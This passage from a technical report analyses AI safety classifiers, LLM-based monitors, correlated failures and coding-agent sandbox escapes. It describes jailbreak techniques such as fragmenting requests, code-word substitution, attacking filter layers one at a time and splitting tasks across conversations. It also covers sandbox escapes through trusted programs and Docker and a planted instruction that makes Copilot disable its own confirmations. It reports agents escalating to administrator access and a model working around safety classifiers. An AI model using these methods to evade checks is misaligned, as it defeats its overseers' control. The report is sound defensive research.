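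The prototype was unusable, however, because it refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A second version, with smaller classifiers and a constitution about chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent on automated tests. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. But the thousands of hours of human attacks were against the prototype, so the strongest evidence of robustness and the evidence of usability come from different systems.

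Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the attackers' prompts with different parts of the system in place, which gives a rough measure of safety load. Without safety training or classifiers, the model gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of the prompts. Safety training reduced this to 14 per cent, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2 per cent, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Removing the classifiers would therefore have increased successful attacks about 28-fold. These figures probably understate what training contributes, because the attackers often softened their questions to get past the classifiers.

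One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak. In fact, a programming error in the ordinary code around the output classifier had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

### What separate classifiers miss

Separate input and output classifiers can miss harmful exchanges because each scores only the request or the answer, and whether an exchange is harmful depends on both together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two kinds of attack that exploited this. In the first, attackers scattered fragments of a harmful question through innocent material, such as source code, so that the request looked harmless. In the second, they had the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, so that the answer looked harmless unless read with the request.

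Disguises like these make the model's answers worse. On a test of difficult science questions, one such attack reduced Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent, and another reduced it to 32.3 per cent. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the quality of answers less.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which scores each part of the answer together with the request. This made the system take about 50 per cent more computation to run than the older design, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for ways to reduce it. In their final version, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of values that the guarded model already computes while it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system uses a weighted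 average of the two scores to determine whether to block it.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each version. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if attackers could use it to get answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
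|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence for better robustness is weaker than it appears in the table, though the savings are beyond doubt. The oldest and newest systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them. If both were equally easy to break, the newest system would still have had one or none of the 14 about 15 per cent of the time, given its share of the attempts. The questions and the rewards also changed between some of the tests.

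In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody in the programme found an attack that got the newest system to answer all eight questions in that much detail. The same was true of the version with two exchange classifiers in sequence. But according to a footnote, expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Checking in sequence also changes which component carries the load. In the older design, an attacker has to get past both classifiers. In the newer one, an exchange that the probe does not flag never reaches the second classifier, so

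$$P(\text{system misses harm}) \ge P(\text{probe misses harm})$$

The first check, which uses the least compute, therefore limits how well the whole system can work. Developers can compensate by making it very sensitive, since it refuses nothing itself and only sends exchanges on for a closer look. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe used for this check sent on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, roughly a hundred times as many as the system would have refused.

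### Attacking the layers in turn

McKenzie and colleagues doubted that time-limited attacks by people show how secure such a pipeline is. They built one that anyone can examine, with the open model Qwen3-14B between an input classifier and an output classifier, and tested it on requests that have no innocent purpose. They set the thresholds so that every pipeline they compared refused 15 per cent of harmless requests. This favoured the defence, because few products could tolerate that rate.

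Many pipelines with existing open classifiers did badly even against simple attacks. The best classifier was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model with no special training and only a few examples in its prompt. It beat ShieldGemma, which started from the same base model and was trained specifically for this task.

An ordinary attack, which rewords each request persuasively up to 40 times, never succeeded against the Gemma 2 pipeline. An attack that defeated the layers one at a time and then combined the results succeeded on 71 per cent of requests. It succeeded on 33 per cent when the researchers developed it on their own substitute pipeline and applied it to the real one.

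The pipeline was the same throughout, so the 0 per cent result was due to the weakness of the first attack. A safety claim based on that test would have been badly wrong.

Attacking one layer at a time works so well partly because the pipeline's refusals reveal which layer refused. If one wording in 1,000 gets past each of two layers, an attacker who can tell which layer refused can get past each one separately, in around 2,000 attempts (1,000 per layer). An attacker who learns only that the request failed has to find a wording that passes both, which takes around a million attempts (1,000 × 1,000) if the layers are independent.

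Commercial systems also revealed which component had blocked a request. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the programming interface for Claude Opus 4 reported it, and users of GPT-5 could infer it from indirect signs. The team found vulnerabilities in both systems by working on one component at a time.

Their main advice to defenders is to make every refusal look the same, for example by having the guarded model write it even when a classifier made the decision. The system should also run each request through every stage, even if an early one flags it, because a quick refusal suggests that the input classifier was responsible. These measures would not stop an attack developed on a substitute. To make that harder, developers can keep their classifiers and closely related models private, avoid offering them as a separate moderation service, and train them on data nobody else has.

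It is hard to say how far the percentages apply to the best commercial systems, because the open classifiers were small and weak and scored only complete answers. McKenzie and colleagues say that their transferred attack would not work against a classifier that scores an answer as the model writes it. Layering also helped somewhat against the staged attack, which succeeded less often than the ordinary attack did on the unguarded model. The comparison between 0 and 71 per cent is more useful than either figure alone, since any developer who tests a pipeline only with attacks designed for single models could overestimate its security in the same way.

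### How much developers now rely on classifiers

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and gave a small group of security organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. When Fable's safeguards flag a query, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Later versions kept the division between Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity make general release possible. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that these safeguards are the only difference between the two products.

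The developer is therefore willing to give the public a model that it would not release without these checks. The content claim depends heavily on the classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 treats the model as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Tested without the production classifiers or a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67 per cent of harmful requests across 16 subjects, slightly less often than its predecessors. The grading was deliberately strict and most of the subjects had nothing to do with weapons, but a 5 per cent failure rate would still be far too high for the content claim.

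Anthropic judges that, with all its protections in place, the risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe is "low, but still not negligible". Besides classifiers, these protections include limits on who may have exemptions, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, rapid-response plans, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that define it. A thief could run the model without any classifier, so weight security belongs in the trusted computing base for the content claim. For the same reason, a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot rely on classifiers and has to consider other measures, such as removing dangerous knowledge from the model.

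Fable's use of an older model resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a simpler controller takes over from a complex one. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers flagged cybersecurity tasks so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. With this fallback, a false alarm gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of none, which makes a sensitive threshold easier to accept. But the switch relies on a learned check, not a verified program like Sha's. And if users can tell when the switch happens, attackers can also tell that a classifier intervened, which McKenzie and colleagues recommend hiding.

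The reliance became obvious within weeks of Fable 5's release. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic temporarily suspended the model. The model returned with a new classifier that blocks over 99 per cent of attempts to use that method. The episode also showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed a framework based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop it.

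The thresholds have since moved in both directions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent because too many were false alarms, though it still blocked virology and toxicology work that could be used for good or harm. In September it temporarily chose a wider margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model also says that, without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests to agents less often than any other model in the comparison. Evidence gathered in June may therefore not apply in September, so a safety claim about the classifiers has to specify a version and a threshold.

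External tests of Fable 5.1 showed that users can split a harmful task into requests that are each allowed, which no classifier threshold can prevent. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get working attack programs for known security flaws, and never got one from Fable alone. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into requests that were each defensive or educational. In four of those sessions, they got a working attack after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable's help.

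That may be right for these tasks, since the flaws were public. But an exchange classifier can miss harm spread across several conversations, just as separate classifiers can miss harm spread across a single one. Someone could ask for one piece of a weapon design in each of several conversations, perhaps from different accounts, and every exchange could be harmless when judged alone. To catch this, a developer would have to monitor use over longer periods and connect the conversations.

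### Whether a classifier is cheaper to assure than the model

Among Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor, the easier ones to assure are that the check always runs and that nobody tampers with it, because ordinary code can enforce both. A programmer could prove that this code sends every answer to the classifier and withholds the text until the score arrives. Such a proof would have ruled out the 128-token error. These guarantees matter even when no outsider is attacking, because Anthropic's internal monitoring caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers to finish a user's task.

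The classifier itself fails the third condition. It is a neural network like the model it guards. People can read the specification in its constitution but could not use it in a proof, so assurance has to come from testing.

A classifier is easier to test than a model because it produces a score instead of any possible text, and it covers a narrow subject. When an attack appears, developers can retrain the classifier without changing the model. They can also set it to err towards refusal, whereas a model that constantly erred towards refusal would be useless for everything else.

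A developer can also easily measure how often the classifier wrongly refuses people by reviewing a sample of refusals. Missed harmful requests are much harder to count because they are so rare in ordinary traffic. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a classifier misses fewer than 1 per cent of harmful requests, a tester must run it on about 300 of them without a miss. In the earlier example, with 100 harmful requests per million, finding 300 means searching three million requests and recognising every harmful one, including those the classifier missed. Developers therefore test with attacks they write or collect, so the result depends on how good those attacks are.

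Making the classifier much smaller than the model would save money but weaken the check. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that the larger ones were consistently more robust. One likely reason is that a large model can understand disguised requests that a small classifier can't recognise. A probe avoids some of this difficulty by using the guarded model's internal values, but it must be rebuilt and retested for every new model. McKenzie and colleagues cite research in which attackers altered those values enough to evade probes. A probe also gets all its information from the model it checks, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a checker should not depend on the component it checks for information.

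Red-teaming can support a different kind of claim, about how much effort an attack takes. Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's newest design, which is most of a working year for one person. This is reasonable evidence that someone of similar skill would need months to find a universal jailbreak. That would deter many people and give the developer time to notice the attempts and close the account.

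The hours measure human effort, though, and automated attackers are getting cheaper to run. Anthropic already tests Fable with a language model that can make up to 400 calls on each task, is told when a classifier has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Developers therefore have to gather new evidence whenever a stronger attacker becomes available, as they do with a sandbox.

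## Monitors built from language models, and the failures they share with what they watch

A safety classifier scores text for one kind of harm, while a monitor follows an agent's actions over a whole task and looks for anything that should not be happening. If the invoice assistant emails the total and then starts deleting the invoices, a list of approved addresses won't catch the deletion, but a language model that reads the sequence of actions may well notice that the user never asked for it. However, such a monitor resembles the model it checks more than any other safeguard does, so it may overlook the same things.

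### Blocking an action and reporting it

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on overseeing AI systems explains that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. How much a safety claim can rely on a monitor depends on when the monitor checks the system's actions. A blocking monitor holds each action until it has checked it, while a reporting monitor checks the action afterwards and alerts someone.

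If a blocking monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful actions, 5 per cent get through. A reporting monitor with the same accuracy prevents harm only if somebody responds before the harm becomes permanent. If staff respond in time to 80 per cent of its alerts, it prevents $0.95 \times 0.8$, or 76 per cent, of the harm, and 24 per cent gets through.

Some harms can't be undone, however quickly someone responds. Once a private file has reached a stranger, nobody can take the information back, so a reporting monitor does not support the data claim for that file. It can only protect the files that the assistant would have sent next. But if a script overwrites a folder and the operator keeps backups, an alert the next morning may be early enough to restore everything.

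Blocking delays every checked action, and a false alarm interrupts legitimate work. If the monitor only reports, a false alarm just wastes a reviewer's time. A blocking monitor also has to judge each action from what has happened so far, while a reporting monitor can use the whole session, which may show that a harmless-looking download was the first step of an attack.

Since the July 2026 incident, OpenAI has set deadlines for its reporting monitors. These monitors read a model's tool calls and its chain of thought, the working text it writes before it acts or answers. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something concerning. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so up to an hour can pass. An hour's delay would have been acceptable in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face worker to administrator-level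 access across several clusters of machines, but it would be far too long to stop a single email.

OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An early alert helps only if people act on it. OpenAI is working on software that will automatically end an evaluation if nobody answers an alert, but in June the on-call staff did answer and let the test continue.

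### A blocking monitor replayed on the July incident

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a blocking monitor called auto-review. When a tool call needs elevated permissions, another model reviews it before it runs, and the system blocks a risky call or asks the user to confirm it. The test runs that led to the July incident did not use auto-review. OpenAI later applied it to recordings of some of those runs, and in these preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

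It is encouraging that this held for each run and not just on average, because an agent that needs several dangerous steps in a row can fail at any of them. But OpenAI gives no percentage and no false alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged every action would have done at least as well.

A recording also can't show how an agent would have reacted to a refusal. These agents rarely gave up on a task, and they tended to try more forbidden methods the longer they worked. Each attempt would have given them another chance to get past auto-review, as with any learned check. The experiments suggest that auto-review would have slowed the agents down and made them much easier to notice, but they don't show that it would have stopped them.

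### Monitors made from the model they check

Monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and are often built from a developer's own internal models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response. The lowest is a set of probes that read a model's activations, the values it computes internally. Above it are a reviewer made from a language model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

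Anthropic has gone further and used the same model as both the monitor and the monitored system. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes "self-assessment", in which software adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude replies with the type of harm, if any, whether it refused, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the computer still holds the results of processing the conversation.

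With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If harmful conversations are rare, most flags will still be false, so reviewers depend heavily on the priority scores.

Since June, self-assessment has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which shows that a monitor can be useful even when it is the same model as the one it monitors. But the 78 per cent figure comes from comparing one learned check with another, so a harmful conversation that both overlooked does not count as a miss. Self-assessment also looks mainly for harmful requests from users. It would probably contribute less to the quality claim, because a model that hasn't noticed its own mistake is unlikely to report it when asked.

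Monitors that read text also depend on what the model writes down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic now considers monitors that read activations more urgent. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

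*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one way to translate activations, the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description, and training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

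Both language models start as copies of the model they examine. The tool can therefore reveal something the model did not write down, but it may not be any better at the task than that model. Suppose a German invoice gives an amount as 1.250, meaning 1,250, and the assistant reads it as 1.25. If nothing in the model represents the correct reading, its activations contain no sign of the error for a monitor to find.

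### Why two good components can fail together

The bound from the reactor example doesn't help here, because a monitor made from a language model is certainly imperfect. The monitor's value depends on how often it fails on the cases where the model fails.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains how to calculate this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for separately written programs. Let $b(x)$ be the probability that the base model makes a particular kind of mistake on a case $x$, and let $t(x)$ be the probability that the monitor would miss it. If chance alone determines whether they fail together on any given case, then

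$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[b(x)\,t(x)] = E[b(x)]\,E[t(x)] + \text{Cov}(b(x), t(x))$$

where $E$ is the average over all the cases the system meets. The first term is the product of the two average failure rates. The second, the covariance, is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both components. It is negative if each component is strong where the other is weak.

Suppose 90 per cent of invoices are easy, and that the assistant's model and its monitor each fail on 1 per cent of them. The other 10 per cent are hard, perhaps because they use unfamiliar number formats, and each component fails on half of those. The average failure rate of each component is

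$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.059$$

or 5.9 per cent. Someone who assumed independence would multiply the two averages and expect both to fail on 0.35 per cent of invoices. The true figure is

$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.5^2 = 0.02509$$

or about 2.5 per cent, which is seven times higher. The difference of roughly 2.2 percentage points is the covariance.

Nearly all of these joint failures come from the hard invoices. Even if engineers eliminated every error on the easy ones, the joint rate would still be 2.5 per cent. Adding a third component of the same kind would only halve that rate, to 1.25 per cent, whereas it would cut the rate by a factor of 17 if the components failed independently. If an attacker could make every invoice a hard one, the model and the monitor would fail together on a quarter of them.

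Even this calculation may be too optimistic for a monitor that is a copy of the model. It assumes that the two components fail independently on a hard invoice, but a copy with similar instructions may misread the invoice in the same way. In the extreme case, both fail on the same 5.9 per cent of invoices, and the monitor catches none of the model's errors.

### Experiments with independently written programs

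N-version programming was meant to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. It works best if the teams' mistakes are independent. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested for independence by having 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without communicating. The program used radar data to decide whether to authorise the launch of a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

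*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million further tests, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

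The ratio of 3.7 understates how alike the faults were, because one very bad program accounts for most of the 115 joint failures expected by chance. It failed on 10,469 inputs, and about 85 of those failures would coincide with other programs' failures by chance. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, joint failures were 155 times more common than they would be if the programs failed independently.

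Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake in geometry. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several different agents.

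Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and had each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this improvement comes from outvoting the one very bad program, since the other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

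The radar program is a single task. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, adapted Knight and Leveson's approach for a broader experiment. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. Nogueira and colleagues discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then checked whether pairs of the remaining programs failed on the same inputs. About 66 per cent of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the share rose to 72 per cent.

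They found that voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. These gains were only 43 to 44 per cent of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, the figure fell to 27 per cent with three programs and 24 per cent with five.

The comparison with chance assumes that difficulty is uniform among a problem's ordinary tests and among its edge cases. The measured overlap therefore includes both inputs that are hard for anyone and inputs that are hard because the models have learned similar habits. An operator can reduce the overlap from shared habits by choosing a different monitor, but not the overlap from inputs that are hard for anyone.

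Both experiments compare programs with each other, whereas a monitor judges work a model has already done. Spotting a mistake may be easier than avoiding it, so monitors may do better than these figures suggest. But Ghanem cites a finding by Panickssery and colleagues that models acting as evaluators recognise and favour their own text. Ghanem also acknowledges that nobody has directly measured whether models fail together when they write, defend and attack the same software.

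### Whether better models will make different mistakes

Ghanem cites evidence from Goel and colleagues that models' errors are becoming more alike as capability rises. They measured how often models agree on wrong answers, after allowing for agreement by chance, and argue that the trend undermines the use of models to oversee other models.

Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, which seems to point the other way. On their scale, where zero means no more overlap than chance, the least similar pair of models scored 0.80 and a pair of weak models scored 2.40. Different programs from the same strong model still failed in very similar ways.

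These findings may be compatible. Most of the twelve models were small or fairly old, so a strong model could differ from them and still resemble another strong one. Goel and colleagues' result is probably more relevant to a developer that uses one of its best models to monitor another. The study would be worth repeating with current models, since models and their training have changed quickly.

Similar training could be one reason for shared errors. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven alignment techniques (methods for making AI systems safe through their training or design) with seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a developer's unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively conclude that many of these conditions threaten several techniques at once, although there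 is notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical and gives no failure rates.

Dung and Mai leave monitoring out of their comparison but consider it promising, partly because it works so differently from training. That advantage is smaller if the monitor is a language model given the same kind of training as the model it checks.

Dung and Mai also recommend that researchers often prioritise techniques that fail in different conditions from existing ones, even over more reliable techniques that fail in the same conditions. In the invoice example, the original monitor misses 5.9 per cent of mistakes on average, and the joint failure rate is 2.5 per cent. Replacing it with a monitor that misses 40 per cent of mistakes on easy and hard invoices alike would reduce the joint rate to $0.059 \times 0.4$, or 2.4 per cent. Tested alone, the second monitor would miss almost seven times as many mistakes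 as the original, but the whole system would be slightly safer with it.

### Measuring what a monitor shares with its model

An operator can't detect this from the monitor's average score. Ghanem proposes a coincident-failure ratio, which compares how often a flaw escapes both components with how often this would happen if they were independent:

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both fail})}{P(\text{model makes a mistake}) \times P(\text{monitor misses a planted mistake})}$$

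The same ratio, $\rho$, is easier to measure as the monitor's miss rate on the model's own mistakes divided by its miss rate on planted mistakes, which must come from a source independent of the model. In the original invoice example, the monitor misses about 42.5 per cent of the model's own mistakes, because most of them occur on hard invoices. It misses 5.9 per cent of mistakes planted at random across all invoices, so $\rho$ is about 7.2. A value of 1 means the failures are independent, and a value below 1 means the monitor tends to be stronger on the cases where the model is weaker.

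To estimate $\rho$ for the assistant, an operator could collect real mistakes from its work, have people plant mistakes of the same kinds in other invoices, and run the monitor on both sets. The planted mistakes have to be realistic, because if they are too obvious, the monitor will catch nearly all of them and $\rho$ will look worse than it is.

Real mistakes by a good model are rare, and someone has to recognise them without the monitor's help, so they are as hard to collect as harmful requests that a classifier missed. OpenAI already tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and comparing the miss rates on the two would give a rough estimate of $\rho$. The estimate would probably be too low, because the records omit incidents that nobody noticed.

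An operator needs both $\rho$ and the monitor's miss rate, preferably for each kind of mistake, because $\rho$ alone doesn't measure how good a monitor is. A monitor that misses half of all mistakes at random has a $\rho$ of 1.

If $\rho$ is high, the next step is to find out why. Ghanem lists six things that two components may share. This report adds the examples from the assistant.

| What they share | Likely effect | Example in the assistant |
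|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same idea of what looks normal, and the same poisoned examples | Both learned number formats from mostly English web pages |
| Model lineage | Nearly identical errors, and attacks that work on both | The monitor is a smaller version of the assistant's model |
| Training procedure and vendor | Similar habits, and a preference for their own kind of output | One company trained both to accept confident explanations |
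| Tools and context | The same bad setting or planted instruction reaches both | Both read the stranger's email |
| Method of checking | Two learned checks have blind spots in common | A language model reviews a language model's arithmetic |
| Standard of correctness | A mistake in the requirements passes every check | Both use the same outdated list of suppliers |

### What diversity restores

The easiest change is to give the same model a different prompt, such as an instruction to act as a strict auditor. Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that this does little. Voting among programs generated with the same style of prompt achieved 41 to 42 per cent of the possible gain, and voting across styles achieved 44 per cent. They tested only three general styles of prompt for writing code, so a prompt designed for checking might do better.

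Using different models helps more, but it still misses over half of the possible gain. Votes that mixed models achieved 44 per cent of that gain, compared with about a quarter for votes within one model.

Choosing another vendor changes the training procedure and part of the lineage, but the vendors' training data usually overlaps. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 65 per cent of the 52 pairs of faulty programs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 55 per cent of the 158 pairs from different systems. Ghanem points out that organisational independence can hide this problem. The IEEE 1012 standard asks for technical, managerial and financial independence between those who build software and those who check it, but two companies could meet all three requirements while using the same underlying model.

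Checking by a different method can restore much more. For the types of error they cover, deterministic tools and formal proofs do not share a trained model's blind spots. For the invoices, ordinary code could compare the assistant's total with the payments in a bank statement. That check would fail if an invoice were still unpaid or a supplier had given a refund, but an unfamiliar number format on the invoice would not affect it.

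Suppose this check has the same average failure rate as the original monitor, 5.9 per cent, but a different 10 per cent of invoices are hard for it. No invoice is then hard for both components, and both fail on about 0.11 per cent of all invoices. This is less than a third of the 0.35 per cent expected if their failures were independent, so $\rho$ is about 0.3. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

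A different method of checking helps only with the errors it can detect. A bank statement can reveal a wrong total but not bad tax advice, and nobody has a deterministic check for much of what the quality claim covers. A different method also doesn't help if it relies on the same faulty requirements. If the user forgot to mention a second mailbox, the model, the monitor and a proven program could all produce the same total, with half the invoices left out.

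People can question the requirements themselves, and their judgment comes from a different source than a model's training data. But Ghanem notes that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. An operator who wants a second opinion should therefore show the reviewer the proposed action first, and the monitor's verdict only after the reviewer has decided.

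## How failures and attacks pass from one component to another

A model and its monitor can fail together because both misread the same invoice. Failures can also cascade, when one component passes on something harmful and the next accepts it. In an AI stack, a cascade usually starts with the model, and the safety claim then depends on whether the next component stops the harm.

The right repair depends on how harm passes between components. A trusted program may act on a file that the agent wrote, the agent may change the settings of the checks that govern it, or one component may treat text from another as an instruction. In each case, some component accepts an input it should have rejected, so engineers can find and fix the faulty boundary. Harm can also result from several steps that are all permitted, and then there may be no faulty component to fix.

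### Files that a trusted program acts on

Programming agents usually work in a sandbox that lets them write only inside the project folder. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven flaws that the security company Pillar found in four of these agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Usually a program outside the sandbox trusted something the agent was allowed to write, so the agent didn't have to break the sandbox itself.

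A Python project often contains its own copy of the interpreter, the program that runs Python code. One flaw in Cursor involved its Python extension, which runs the interpreters it finds in order to identify them. The agent could alter the project's copy, and the extension then ran it outside the sandbox. Running the project's interpreter this way was reasonable when only developers changed that file.

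| Product | What acted outside the sandbox | What it wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Python extension | An interpreter the agent had altered |
| Cursor | Extension for Git, which tracks versions of code | Git settings in a folder the sandbox rules did not recognise |
| Cursor | Program that runs commands at set events | A command from a file in the project |
| Antigravity | Program that runs project tasks | A task file the agent had written |
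| Codex | List of safe commands | A command with a harmless name and dangerous arguments |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Docker, a service that runs containers | Requests from the sandboxed agent |
| Antigravity | Features of macOS | Operations the sandbox rules had failed to forbid |

The first four flaws concern files. Project folders have long contained instructions for the computer, such as which commands to run when someone opens the project, and the programs that read these instructions treat them as written by a person. Engineers can restore the boundary by applying the agent's own limits whenever the computer runs something the agent could have written, or by having a person approve it first.

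The other three need different repairs. Codex's list approved commands by name, but some commands can write files or start other programs when given certain arguments, so the check has to examine the whole command. Docker has wide access to the computer, so an agent that could contact it could have it do what the sandbox forbade, much as agents used the shared package server in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. The solution is to block the agent's access to Docker. Antigravity's rules permitted everything except a list of forbidden operations, so an agent could escape through any operation the designers forgot to forbid. If the rules instead forbid everything by default, forgetting to permit an operation breaks a feature, and someone notices.

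Pillar sells software that monitors these handoffs, so it has a reason to emphasise them, but the vendors accepted its reports and fixed five of the seven flaws. Google judged both Antigravity flaws valid but lowered their priority because it considered them hard to exploit: a user would have to fall for a trick or trust a project that contains planted instructions. That is a weak reason for a programming agent, because developers routinely open strangers' projects.

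The invoice assistant could have the same problem. Its script could satisfy the containment claim by changing nothing outside its folder, and still leave a spreadsheet there whose macros run when the user opens it. The operator therefore has to know which programs open the assistant's files, and word the claim to cover what those programs do with them.

### Settings that the agent can change

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, normally asked the user before running a command, but it edited project files without asking and saved the edits immediately. In 2025, Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a security researcher's blog post, reported that one of the files Copilot could edit contained a setting that turned off all confirmations. A planted instruction could therefore make Copilot turn off confirmations and then run any command the attacker wanted.

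The confirmation step was the trusted component here, but it read its settings from a file controlled by the agent it was supposed to restrain. This violates Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof. It also removes the benefit of having two components. Littlewood and Rushby's bound of $p_A \times p_B$ assumes that a failure of the model, A, has no effect on the check, B. If a hijacked model can switch off the check, B fails whenever the attacker wants it to, and the bound rises to $p_A$.

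Microsoft released a fix in August 2025. Two other researchers had independently reported or found the flaw, which suggests that it was not hard to discover. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists it as command injection, in which a program fails to neutralise special characters before it runs a command. The label fits badly because Copilot wrote a valid setting. Someone who relied on the label would try to clean up the agent's input, but the repair is to keep the settings where the agent can't write, or to require a person to approve every change to them.

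Protecting a single file isn't enough. The Hacker News (2025) listed related flaws in the code editors Cursor and Zed and the agent Roo Code, where an agent could edit settings so that the editor ran an attacker's program. It also listed another flaw in Copilot that involved a different configuration file. Embrace The Red had already warned Microsoft about other such files, and points out that developers often use several agents on the same project, so one agent can rewrite another's permissions.

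Suppose the invoice assistant's gate accepts any address in the user's address book, and the assistant may also update contacts. The model can then approve an address by adding it. Each permission seems sensible, and an engineer reviewing the gate's code would find nothing wrong with it. Because the address book controls which addresses the gate accepts, the operator should either stop the assistant from editing it or have the gate ignore contacts the assistant added.

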